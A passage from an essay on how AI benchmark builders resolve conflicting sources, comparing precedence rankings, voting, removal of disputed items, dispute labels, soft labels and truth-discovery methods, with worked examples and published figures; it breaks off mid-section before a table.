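Medicine deals with questions of fact, and its rankings are less rigid. In GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, reviewers rate all the evidence on an outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. In the standard version, evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or inconsistent results, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. Poor trials can therefore end up below strong observational studies. Date isn't a separate criterion, so a weaker study gets no extra weight for being newer.

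*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* used a similar method. A program first proposed candidate answers. It gave original research a starting weight of 0.65 and review articles 0.62, plus up to 0.02 for the standing of the journal. Because that bonus is smaller than the 0.03 gap, every original study started above every review article. When the studies behind a question disagreed, the reviewers who built the dataset chose the reference by the weight of the evidence, for example by preferring a randomized trial to preliminary findings.

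Wikipedia's guideline on medical sources uses the opposite order. Editors should prefer systematic reviews and guidelines from major medical bodies to individual studies. They should generally look for reviews from about the past five years, though they can relax that limit in fields where reviews are rare. They shouldn't cite a new study to rebut a good review. The order may differ because an encyclopedia summarizes settled knowledge, while the benchmark tests reasoning about primary studies.

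Google's guidelines for the people it pays to rate its search results settle some conflicts in advance and leave others open. Raters judge a page on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Trust matters most, so an untrustworthy page rates poorly however expert its author seems. If a website's claims about itself conflict with reputable outside sources, raters should believe the outside sources. But raters score a page's quality separately from its usefulness for a particular search. An excellent page that is out of date can score well on quality and badly on usefulness, and the rater doesn't have to decide which matters more.

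### The case for a written ranking

The main advantage of a ranking is that other people can work out the label themselves. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests how well models search the web, the grader has no fixed preference for official or primary sources unless the task sets one. It considers all the cited pages together and gives one of three verdicts, none of which means "the sources conflict". *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* gives its graders more direction. In the last of six steps, they assess whether an answer weighed authority, recency and consistency appropriately. But "appropriately" doesn't specify how to weigh a newer source against a more authoritative one, so two graders could reasonably differ.

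A written rule also lets outsiders find mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits tests in which models have to apply written policies. In an income tax test, the instructions don't allow one line of the calculation to fall below zero, but the program that produced the reference answers omitted this limit. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so a model could lose points for following the instructions. This is only indirect evidence, because the policies in these tests are tax and debt rules, not source rankings, but the same kind of check would work for a ranking.

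The audit also shows that checking a label against a rule can establish whether someone followed the rule, but not whether the answer is true. In a task about how much property a debtor can protect from creditors, one part of the benchmark allowed a combined $8,900, while the reference allocation came to $8,200. The auditors could prove that the two were inconsistent, but didn't determine which was legally correct.

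People who disagree with a label can dispute a particular step, such as the class of a source or the reason for an exception. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, handles similar disputes under written rules that cover named sources, end dates and unusual cases. A proposed outcome becomes final unless someone challenges it. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. Clear rules may explain the low rate, but so may easy questions or the deposit that challengers have to risk.

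A stated ranking also helps test models. A model that changes its answer after being given a new document may be following the better source, or just the last one it was given. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends marking which source should prevail in each test case, so that an evaluator can tell the difference. The evaluator would then vary the date and origin of the documents while keeping the candidate answers the same.

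Finally, under a ranking, repeating a claim in lower-ranked sources can't change the label. In a weighted vote where the archive counts as five ordinary sources, six web pages can outvote it. If the archive's weight is raised to 100, 101 pages can outvote it, and the same problem arises with any fixed weight. A ranking avoids this problem by ignoring class B whenever class A gives an answer. This protects the label from copied errors and from people who flood the web with a false claim, but the archive can still be wrong.

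### Sources that no ranking can separate

A complete ranking requires deciding, for every two sources, whether the first outranks the second, the second outranks the first, or they tie. Often there is no good reason to choose any of these. The International Law Commission found that the main sources of international law (treaties, custom and general principles) are not ranked among themselves. Similarly, a town's archive and the register of its first church might both be first-hand records with different strengths.

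Even a good ranking of study types can give two conflicting studies the same rank. One question in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* is how the heart hormone ANP affects renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, and others report that it inhibits renin. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a rule that ranked animal studies below human trials wouldn't have helped them, because the studies on both sides were done in rats.

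Models rarely reach the reviewers' conclusions on such questions. Eight models received the studies, a label marking the evidence as conflicting, and instructions to weigh it. They matched the reviewers on 4.10% to 33.85% of 780 questions. In 69% of the failures, the model didn't commit to a main conclusion. But for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did best, 42% of the failures were conclusions that one of the supplied studies supported. This suggests that an instruction to weigh the evidence leaves much more room for disagreement than a ranking does, even if the reviewers were usually right.

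A test builder can avoid ties by defining more classes, but if every source has its own rank, many of the choices will be arbitrary. An order with only two or three classes is easier to defend but leaves more items disputed. The right number probably depends on whether the builder has the resources to adjudicate the ties.

### Authority that depends on the question

A single ranking of sources may not suit every question, because the best source depends on the fact being checked. A town's archive is a good source for the date of its charter, but a national census is better for its current population, and an archaeologist may know more than either about its first settlement. A company's filings are much better evidence of its revenue than of its products' safety. DeepWeb-Bench largely avoids this problem because most of its questions are about company and industry figures, many of which companies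 must disclose by law. FlightFinder is more vulnerable because it uses the same ranking for a crash's location, death toll and aircraft type, and the best source for each may differ.

One solution is to write a separate ranking for each kind of question, though someone then has to decide which ranking applies, and people can dispute that too. For example, a question about when a town "began" could fall under the rule for charters or the rule for settlements, and the two could produce different years. The first step of the algorithm is meant to settle which ranking applies, but it works only if the question is clear.

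### Gaps

When no trusted source has the answer, the reference in DeepWeb-Bench is "not available", and a model that gives an exact figure from a blog gets no credit. The instructions for research agents in *DUET* (2026) are more permissive. Agents should prefer company filings and official disclosures, but may use a secondary source if they can't retrieve a primary one, as long as they name it and treat it as less certain. If a document won't load, they should first look for another copy of the same disclosure. This distinguishes cases where the best source lacks the answer from cases where the agent couldn't open it, which a grader could easily confuse.

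Graders who accept only authoritative sources throw away news reports that are probably true. Accepting secondary sources as a fallback keeps those reports, but some labels will then rest on much weaker evidence than others, so the dataset should record which labels those are. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their levels favor countries where companies have to publish their finances. The same figure could have an exact reference answer for an American company and be marked "not available" for a competitor elsewhere.

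Church law takes a third approach. When no law or custom covers a non-criminal case, judges look to laws on similar matters, general principles, the practice of the Vatican's own offices and the settled opinion of scholars. A test builder could also reason from similar questions, though that is closer to adjudication than to following a rule.

Other gaps appear only after people start using the rule. Among 185,550 Polymarket questions, Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that question creators had added later. In 83% of the cases that he could match to a request for an outcome, the clarification came after the request was opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. He has no general data on when the real-world result became known, so he can't rule out that some creators already knew which answer their clarification would favor. A test builder who amends a ranking after seeing the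 models' answers raises the same suspicion, and can reduce it by publishing the old version, the date of the change and the labels it altered.

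## Removing disputed items or labelling them as disputed

Voting and ranking both turn a disagreement between sources into a single answer. For the invented town, one method gives 1842 and the other gives 1840, and a model with information about both years can match the test builder's choice only by guessing. Some builders avoid choosing by either dropping such questions or keeping them and labelling the answers as disputed.

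### How SimpleQA kept disputes out

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep disputed questions out of SimpleQA from the start by telling annotators to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" wasn't acceptable because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm answer it, so the annotator had to ask which city or which company. ChatGPT classifiers flagged drafts that broke the rules.

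OpenAI required two annotators to agree. It also asked the second annotator whether the answer was indisputable and whether it was timeless, and dropped the question if either reply was no.

This filter misses a dispute when both annotators happen to find sources that give the same answer. Suppose 70% of the pages about a town give one founding year and 30% give another, and each annotator independently finds one page. They agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of such questions, so the filter keeps these questions. About 16% of the questions it keeps have the minority answer as their gold label.

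Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. They based the estimate on the audit with a third annotator, in which they examined only the answers the grader had marked incorrect. A question counted as sound if all three annotators relied on the same mistaken page, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

### Removing the disputes that were left

Haas and colleagues first cut SimpleQA to 1,218 questions for reasons other than conflicts, such as near-duplicates and publishers that restrict AI crawlers. They then searched for remaining conflicts by comparing the original reference pages with answers from several models that could search the web.

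For non-numeric answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave more than one answer, and corrected some references. For numeric answers, they removed questions unless every source gave a value within 5% of the original reference. SimpleQA classes dates separately from numbers, so the town's founding year could have been removed in the non-numeric step, even though 1840 and 1842 differ by only 0.1%.

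The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, show the effect of each step:

| Stage | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing non-numeric conflicts | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing numeric conflicts | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After dropping questions that all leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

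Removing 145 questions raised the score by 2.5 points. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its score is close to its plain accuracy, and the change implies that it was marked correct on roughly a third of the removed questions. The real share may be a little higher, because corrected references explain part of the gain. We can't tell from the scores whether Gemini answered the other two-thirds incorrectly or was marked wrong because of bad references.

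Accepting a range of values added almost as much, 1.9 points, without removing anything. Haas and colleagues required an exact match for small counts, but allowed about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. When sources differ only slightly over a number, accepting a range may therefore be better than deleting the item.

The last step undid most of the gain, because Haas and colleagues wanted the test to stay hard. In earlier steps, too, they had favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored about 4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The selection probably explains some of this, because keeping the questions that a model missed lowers that model's score even if its knowledge is typical.

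### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues kept 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam unchanged, revised 1,143, and published the other 689 as a separate "uncertain" set. Each question in that set has a note on why it is uncertain and what expertise is needed to resolve it.

"Uncertain" covers more than disputed questions. The experts disagreed on some of these questions, but others needed an unusual assumption or specialist knowledge that the team lacked. The team also limited repairs to five fields where it could check answers reliably: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

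Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. In the table below, "revised" means they changed the question or the reference answer, not only the explanation. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
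| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The reported overall gain is 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. No model overtook another on the full set, so the faulty questions distorted the scores much more than the ranking. The full set appears to include the uncertain questions. If so, the gains come from correcting references and are weak evidence about the effect of removing disputed items.

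After the revision, every model scored higher on the revised questions than on the exam as a whole. One likely reason is that an easy question could pass the exam's difficulty filter if its reference was wrong. Another possible reason is that the experts who made the final decisions saw model-written proposals, which may have pulled some references toward answers that models tend to give.

### What remains after removal

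Zhai and colleagues argue that a flawed question can distort comparisons between models, while leaving out a valid one mainly reduces coverage. That is true if the excluded questions resemble the rest, but here they are concentrated in certain subjects. Among the questions that failed the first check, more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about 67% to 77% were uncertain. A test without the uncertain questions would have a larger share of mathematics and biology than the original exam.

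Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). If a study includes only very healthy and very sick people, the test will look more accurate than it is in ordinary use, because the study leaves out the hard cases in between.

Removal also depends on which disputes people can find. If the gazetteer were the only source for the town's founding year, nobody would see a conflict and the question would stay. Once the archive put its conflicting records online, the filter would remove the question, even though we would know more about the town. Filtering can therefore remove well-documented questions and keep ones that rest on a single unchecked source.

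Removing disputed items may be acceptable for a builder who only wants to measure recall of settled facts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer. Treating the score as a measure of general reliability is a problem, because a test without disputes can't show whether a model would mention a dispute or confidently pick a side.

Another approach is to keep only items whose labels from separate sources agree. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Each claim received one label based on the authors' discussion with the reviewer and another based on the paper itself. The possible labels were supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. The two labels matched for 175 claims (21.9%), which became a "high agreement" subset.

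The number of matches is barely above chance, since random pairing would produce about 163 given how often each label appears in the two sets. Many matches in the subset may therefore be coincidences, so a match is weak evidence that a claim is clear. The accuracy results are consistent with this. With the same retrieval method, o4-mini agreed with 23.4% of the discussion-based labels, 49.1% of the paper-based labels and 51.4% of the labels in the subset, so the filter made little difference compared with using the paper-based labels alone.

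Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also warn that the same two models proposed both sets of labels, and a person settled the models' disagreements. They argue that agreement between the two sets is still meaningful because each was based on different evidence. But the two kinds of evidence partly bear on different questions. If an author concedes a criticism that can't be settled from the paper's text, the two labels can differ without either being wrong.

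### The bias from reviewing only mismatches

Checking every reference takes a lot of work, so a builder may review only the questions where a model's answer differs from the reference. This finds most wrong references quickly, but it biases the score.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong references. A model gives the true answer to 80% of the questions with correct references and 80% of those with wrong ones. When it makes a mistake on a question with a wrong reference, its answer matches that reference a quarter of the time.

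| | Correct reference (900 questions) | Wrong reference (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the true answer | 720, marked correct | 80, marked incorrect |
| Model makes a mistake that matches the reference | None | 5, marked correct |
| Model makes any other mistake | 180, marked incorrect | 15, marked incorrect |

The model's score before the review is (720 + 5) / 1,000 = 72.5%. Perfect reviewers then check the 275 mismatches and correct 95 references. The 80 correct answers among the mismatches now get credit, but the five mistakes that matched a wrong reference also keep theirs, because nobody checks them. The model's score becomes (720 + 80 + 5) / 1,000 = 80.5%, while its true accuracy is 80%.

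The review still made the score much more accurate, from 7.5 points too low to half a point too high. In general, the remaining error is the share of references that are wrong, times the model's error rate, times the share of those errors that match the reference. This remaining error grows when the model and the reference repeat a mistake from the same web page. If a quarter of the references are wrong, the model errs 60% of the time, and half of its errors match the reference, the final score is 7.5 points too high.

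Comparisons between models also become biased. Another model that is right 80% of the time but makes its mistakes independently would score about 79.6% on the corrected test, because the five remaining wrong references mostly count against it. The model whose answers guided the review therefore leads by almost a percentage point, although it is no better.

Reviewers' mistakes can add to the bias. If reviewers wrongly accept the first model's answer on 5% of the 180 questions where the reference was right, the model's score rises by another 0.9 points, to 81.4%.

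Medical laboratories have the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and retest only the samples on which the two disagree, a practice called discrepant analysis. The FDA advises against using the revised results to estimate accuracy, even if the retest is perfect, because both tests can be wrong when they agree. It also warns against judging a new test by a standard that partly depends on that test's results, which is a reason for caution about references that models helped to repair. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, likewise finds that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis.

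Laboratories still retest only the samples on which two tests disagree. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) did this with two respiratory tests, then used the two-out-of-three result as the standard for judging both. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) was more careful, investigating the disagreements but leaving them out of the performance figures.

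A better method is to check a random sample of the cases where the answer and reference agree, too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this method to a 1998 proposal by Meier. In the example, 725 answers match their references, and five of those references are wrong. A random check of 100 matching cases would find at least one of the five only about half the time, so a precise correction requires a much larger sample.

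### Labelling the kind of conflict

A builder who keeps disputed questions must define a good answer to them. Cattan and colleagues set an expected response for each of five query categories in CONFLICTS, their collection of 458 search queries. Two expert annotators independently chose each query's category and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

The table also gives the share of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its "thinking" mode, that matched the expected style. In the "plain" column, the model simply answered from the search results. In the next column, it predicted the category before answering, and in the last, it was given the correct category.

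| Category | Queries | Expected response | Plain | Predicted category | Given category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A clear answer without added doubt | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | A combination of the partial answers, not a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
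| Outdated information | 62 | The most recent answer | 74.2% (with misinformation) | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source | As above | As above | As above |

Only one of these categories treats the question as an open dispute. For outdated information, the expected response follows a precedence rule that puts the newest source first. If an annotator put the town under conflicting research, a good answer would give both 1840 and 1842, but if the annotator decided that the gazetteer was wrong, only 1840 would be acceptable. So someone still has to judge the sources before choosing the label.

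Gemini's main difficulty with disputes was that it often gave only one side, or gave several but clearly favored one. Removing the 115 queries with conflicting opinions would have raised its overall score from about 68% to 79% and hidden its biggest weakness. These scores came from an automated grader that agreed with people on 89 of 100 checked responses.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard by counting a response as correct only if it gives both conflicting answers, makes the contradiction clear and doesn't prefer either. Its 253 questions are based on passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as inconsistent. For example, one passage about the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives 761 survivors, while another implies 764, because it puts the deaths at 1,195 out of 1,959 people.

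People graded five models on 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Llama 3 70B, was correct 10.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for a comprehensive view that included any contradictions, it reached 43.8%, but GPT-4 rose only from 6.3% to 10.4%, even though it identified 89.6% of the contradictions when asked directly. These models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but it is still worth testing whether a model that can identify a conflict also reports it unprompted.

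Fact-checking datasets can include a separate verdict for disputed claims. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. It adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual verdicts of supported, refuted and not enough evidence. The label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, so it doesn't always mean that sources disagree.

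Schlichtkrull and colleagues keep claims whose sources conflict and label them as conflicting, but they discard some claims on which annotators disagree. One annotator gathers the evidence and proposes a verdict, and another gives a verdict from that evidence alone. If the two disagree, new annotators repeat both steps, and if the verdicts still differ, the claim is discarded. This process is probably most likely to remove claims on which reasonable people weigh the same evidence differently.

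The conflict label applies to only 6% to 8% of the claims, so overall accuracy shows little about how well a system handles conflicting claims. In the 500-claim development set, 7.6% of claims are conflicting, so a system that never used the label could still score 92.4%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists overall accuracies of 72.4% and 75.2% for two earlier systems, InFact and HerO, but either system could have reached its score while getting every conflicting claim wrong. A test builder who adds a label for disputes should therefore report accuracy on it separately.

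### Soft labels

A single "disputed" label doesn't distinguish an even split from a lopsided one. A soft label keeps the difference by giving each answer a probability. If three of five annotators call a claim supported and two call it refuted, the label is 60% supported and 40% refuted. Majority labelling would give this claim the same label as one that all five called supported.

Keeping items that split raters is most justified when careful people have good reasons to disagree. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persist as researchers collect more ratings. When a disagreement persists, the split is useful information about the sentences.

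Soft labels need a suitable scoring rule. The usual choice is log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to an answer. With a soft label, the grader averages the penalties using the label's probabilities as weights. Let qᵢ be the label's probability for answer i and pᵢ the model's. The loss is

L(p) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ.

The model minimizes this loss by reporting the label's own probabilities. To see why, subtract the loss from doing so:

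L(p) − L(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Putting pᵢ/qᵢ in place of x gives

L(p) − L(q) ≥ −Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ.

The sums cover the answers that the label gives nonzero probability. The label's probabilities add up to 1 and the model's to at most 1, so the difference can't be negative. It is zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ for every answer.

Suppose the town's label is 70% for 1840 and 30% for 1842. A model that reports exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.611. The loss is 0.693 for an even split and 1.389 for 99% confidence in 1840. If 1840 were the only gold label, 99% confidence in it would have a loss of 0.010, lower than the 0.357 for 70% confidence.

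The proof shows that the model should match the label, which is useful only if the label's probabilities are sensible. Counting the town's five sources gives 1842 a probability of 80%, while counting the two evidence roots gives it 50%. A builder who trusts the archive would assign an even lower probability. Someone therefore still has to choose a counting rule, although soft labels make that choice less drastic.

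A small panel of annotators can also miss a dispute. If 70% of all qualified annotators would choose one answer and 30% another, three random annotators will all agree 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time, and the soft label will show no dispute. Even a very large panel measures how many people hold a view, not the probability that the view is true.

### Objections to labelling disputes

The most serious objection is false balance. If one unreliable page is enough to make a question "disputed", anyone can cast doubt on an established fact by publishing a false claim. WikiContradict is open to this objection because a model that worked out which *Lusitania* figure was right, and said so, would get only partial credit. Hou and colleagues treat the passages as equally credible, but acknowledge that a system could check each answer against other sources and report how confident it is.

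CONFLICTS deals with the problem better by separating real disputes from outdated and false information, and a soft label can give the weaker side a small probability. Both solutions need a standard for which sources are credible, so labelling can't fully replace a source precedence rule. The rule can be much simpler, though, because it only has to determine which sources are credible enough to consider, as the experts behind DeepWeb-Bench did for its divergent cells, and doesn't have to choose one over the others.

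Labelling may also encourage vague answers, because giving credit for "sources disagree" can lead a model to say it too often. In CONFLICTS, asking Gemini to predict the category first raised its score on conflicting opinions by 37.1 points, but lowered it by 3.7 points on queries without a conflict. The gain outweighs the loss when a quarter of the queries are disputed. Considering only these two kinds of query, the prompt would do more harm than good if fewer than about one in eleven were disputed, which may well be true of ordinary searches.

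Hou and colleagues saw a stronger version of this. They rewrote passages to remove the contradictions and asked models whether any remained. GPT-4 correctly said there were none in only 43.8% of cases, and typically made one up in the rest.

A builder can discourage this by mixing in undisputed questions and marking needless doubt as an error, as Cattan and colleagues do. The instructions can also require specifics. An answer about the town would have to give both years and name the archive and the gazetteer, so "accounts vary" would earn nothing. SimpleQA Verified's rule against uncommitted answers makes sense in a test without disputed questions, but on a disputed question like this one it would penalize the best available answer.

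Labelling also takes a lot of work. Annotators for WikiContradict spent about 30 minutes on each Wikipedia tag, and only 130 of the 261 tags they checked were valid. Grading disputed items is also less reliable. Wei and colleagues found two grading errors in 300 SimpleQA answers, whereas the CONFLICTS grader disagreed with people on 11 of 100 responses. On WikiContradict, an automated grader marked 39.6% of Mistral 7B's responses correct, but people accepted only 20.8%. Mistral 7B often gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong, and the grader gave these responses full credit.

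Removing disputed questions takes some of the same work as labelling them, because a builder has to find them either way. Labelling also requires writing and grading the expected responses, but a simpler option avoids most of that extra work. For unclear results in medical tests, the FDA suggests reporting performance twice, counting those results once as positive and once as negative. A test builder could similarly count disputed questions once as wrong and once as right. If a model gets 720 of 950 undisputed questions right and the test has 50 disputed ones, the two scores are 72% and 77%. Publishing both takes no extra grading and shows readers how much the disputes could affect the result.

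## When a ranking is right more often than a vote

A test builder who needs one answer for a disputed item still has to choose between ranking the sources and taking a vote. A builder who knows how reliable each source is, and whether the sources err independently, can calculate which rule will produce more correct labels. Builders usually have to estimate both, and experiments on real data show that these estimates can be badly wrong.

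### The best rule for independent sources

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the sources err independently. A source with reliability p gives the true answer with probability p and the false one with probability 1−p. Each source that gives 1840 therefore multiplies the odds in favor of 1840 by p/(1−p), and each source that gives 1842 divides them by its own p/(1−p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the score for each answer is

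Σ ln(p/(1−p)),

summed over the sources that give that answer. The answer with the higher score is the more probable one. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of replies. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better source outweighs five weaker sources that agree with each other (2.03) but not six (2.43).

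A strict ranking follows the highest source that has an answer. It matches the best rule only if each source's weight is greater than the combined weight of all the sources below it. Otherwise the lower sources could all agree on the other answer and outweigh it. This condition is hard to meet. If the weakest of five sources is right 60% of the time, the other four need reliabilities above roughly 60%, 69%, 84% and 96%.

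The table shows how often each rule is right for a few sets of independent sources:

| Reliabilities | Follow the top source | Simple majority | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 90.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 0.9 and six at 0.6 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 90.1% |

The sources in the last row don't meet the condition for a strict ranking, but the best rule beats the ranking by only a tenth of a point, because the six weaker sources outweigh the top one only when all six agree against it. The gap is much larger when the sources are about equally good, as in the fourth row.

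A ranking also produces more wrong labels when the builder gets the order wrong. In the first row, a builder who mistakenly ranks a 60% accurate source first gets 60% of the labels right. The ranking beats the vote there only if the builder has more than a 64% chance of picking the right source.

With two independent sources, a vote can't settle a disagreement, and the best rule is to follow the more reliable one. Suppose the town's archive is right 90% of the time and the gazetteer 80%, and 1840 and 1842 are the only possible answers. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of the archive, so it is right 69% of the time. The archive is therefore wrong on nearly a third of the disputed items, which are the only ones the ranking affects.

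As in a simple vote, agreement counts for more when there are many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, extend the formula to questions with n equally likely wrong answers by giving each source a weight of ln(np/(1−p)). If n is greater than four, two agreeing sources that are each 60% accurate outweigh one that is 90% accurate. If most mistakes are the same wrong answer, the two-answer formula is safer.

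### How copying changes the answer

Three websites also give 1842 for the town. If each is right 60% of the time and did its own research, the combined odds are 13.5 to 9 in favor of 1842, a 60% probability. If all three copied the gazetteer, they add no evidence, and the probability of 1840 stays at 69%.

Dong and colleagues give an example with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. The first three sources work independently, and a vote among them gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. The other two sources copy from the third, which is the worst of the three. A vote among all five sources gets three of the five employers wrong.

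Nobody announces most copying, so a program has to infer it. It can't rely on agreement alone, since two good sources will agree often just by being right. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, a question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The model used by Dong and colleagues then gives these probabilities for a single item:

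| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64.0% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared error is about as much evidence of copying as 20 shared truths. The program combines the evidence from all the items, estimates the probability that each source copied, and reduces that source's vote accordingly.

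A method that detects copying from shared errors first has to determine which answers are wrong. If the copiers are numerous enough to win the vote, the method counts their errors as correct. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this with 13 AI agents built on five base models. She added a bloc of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question in a school science test. Once the bloc had a majority, the method based on shared errors was right only about 46% of the time. A method that grouped the agents by their known base model was still right about 86% of the time, and one that grouped them by how often they agreed, whether or not they were right, was right about 72% of the time.

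For a dataset builder, tracing each page by hand to the original evidence behind it serves the same purpose as knowing the base model. This takes time, but it doesn't depend on the vote, which copied pages may have skewed.

### Voting against the best source on real data

The study of stock and flight websites by Li and colleagues is the nearest thing to a test of the two rules on real sources. They compared several methods on one day's data in each field:

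| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among all sources | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Vote after removing known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Best single source, counting missing values as errors | 93% | 91% |
| Best algorithm without outside information | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Best algorithm given measured reliabilities and known copiers | 95.8% | 96.0% |

The best single source beat the plain vote in both fields. With the copiers removed, the vote nearly matched the best source for stocks and beat it for flights, where two groups of linked sites had accuracies of only 71% and 53%. Much of the plain vote's disadvantage on flights therefore came from counting copies.

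These figures probably understate what a ranking could do, because a ranking moves on to another source when the top one has no answer. Orbitz, a travel site, covered 87% of the flight items and was right on 98% of those. If a builder ranked Orbitz first and used a vote for the rest, about 96.5% of all items would be right, assuming the vote is as accurate on the remaining items as it is overall. Even if the vote were right on only half of the remaining items, the overall figure would be about 92%. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and we know to rank Orbitz first only because they had already measured its accuracy.

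The gold standards complicate the comparison. A rule that put the airlines' own sites first would score close to 100% on flights because those sites supplied the gold-standard answers. The stock answers came from a vote among sites, so they favor those sites and perhaps voting as a method.

In seven of 20 sampled flight errors by the best algorithm, more than half of the sources gave the wrong value and at most three others agreed with the airline. Methods that rely on agreement are unlikely to fix those errors. Values backed by more than half of the sources were correct 98% of the time for stocks and 88% for flights. Flight values with 50% to 60% support were correct only half the time.

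Combining ranking with voting worked well. Li and colleagues added sources one at a time, starting with the best, and most algorithms did best with five sources for stocks and nine for flights. Adding the rest didn't help and often made results worse. A builder could similarly rank sources into classes and take a vote only within the top class.

Dong and colleagues ran a cleaner test on author lists from 877 online bookstores, because they could check the lists against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A vote got 71% of the lists right. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar lists as partly supporting each other added another two points.

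A vote among only the ten stores that others copied most was right just 58% of the time. Being copied often is poor evidence that a source deserves a high rank, though a builder might easily have ranked these stores at the top because they were large.

### Algorithms that do no better than voting

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate each source's reliability from the data, which should give a builder the advantages of a ranking without the need to know the order, but in practice they often fail. On the flight data, 11 of the 15 algorithms that Li and colleagues tried did worse than the vote, because the copied errors made bad sources look reliable. All 15 beat the vote when the researchers supplied reliabilities measured against the gold standard, so the failures came from the reliability estimates rather than the weighting method.

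Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, compared 12 algorithms with voting on five real datasets. (They prepared the flight data differently, so their figures don't match those above.) The best algorithm's gain in precision was:

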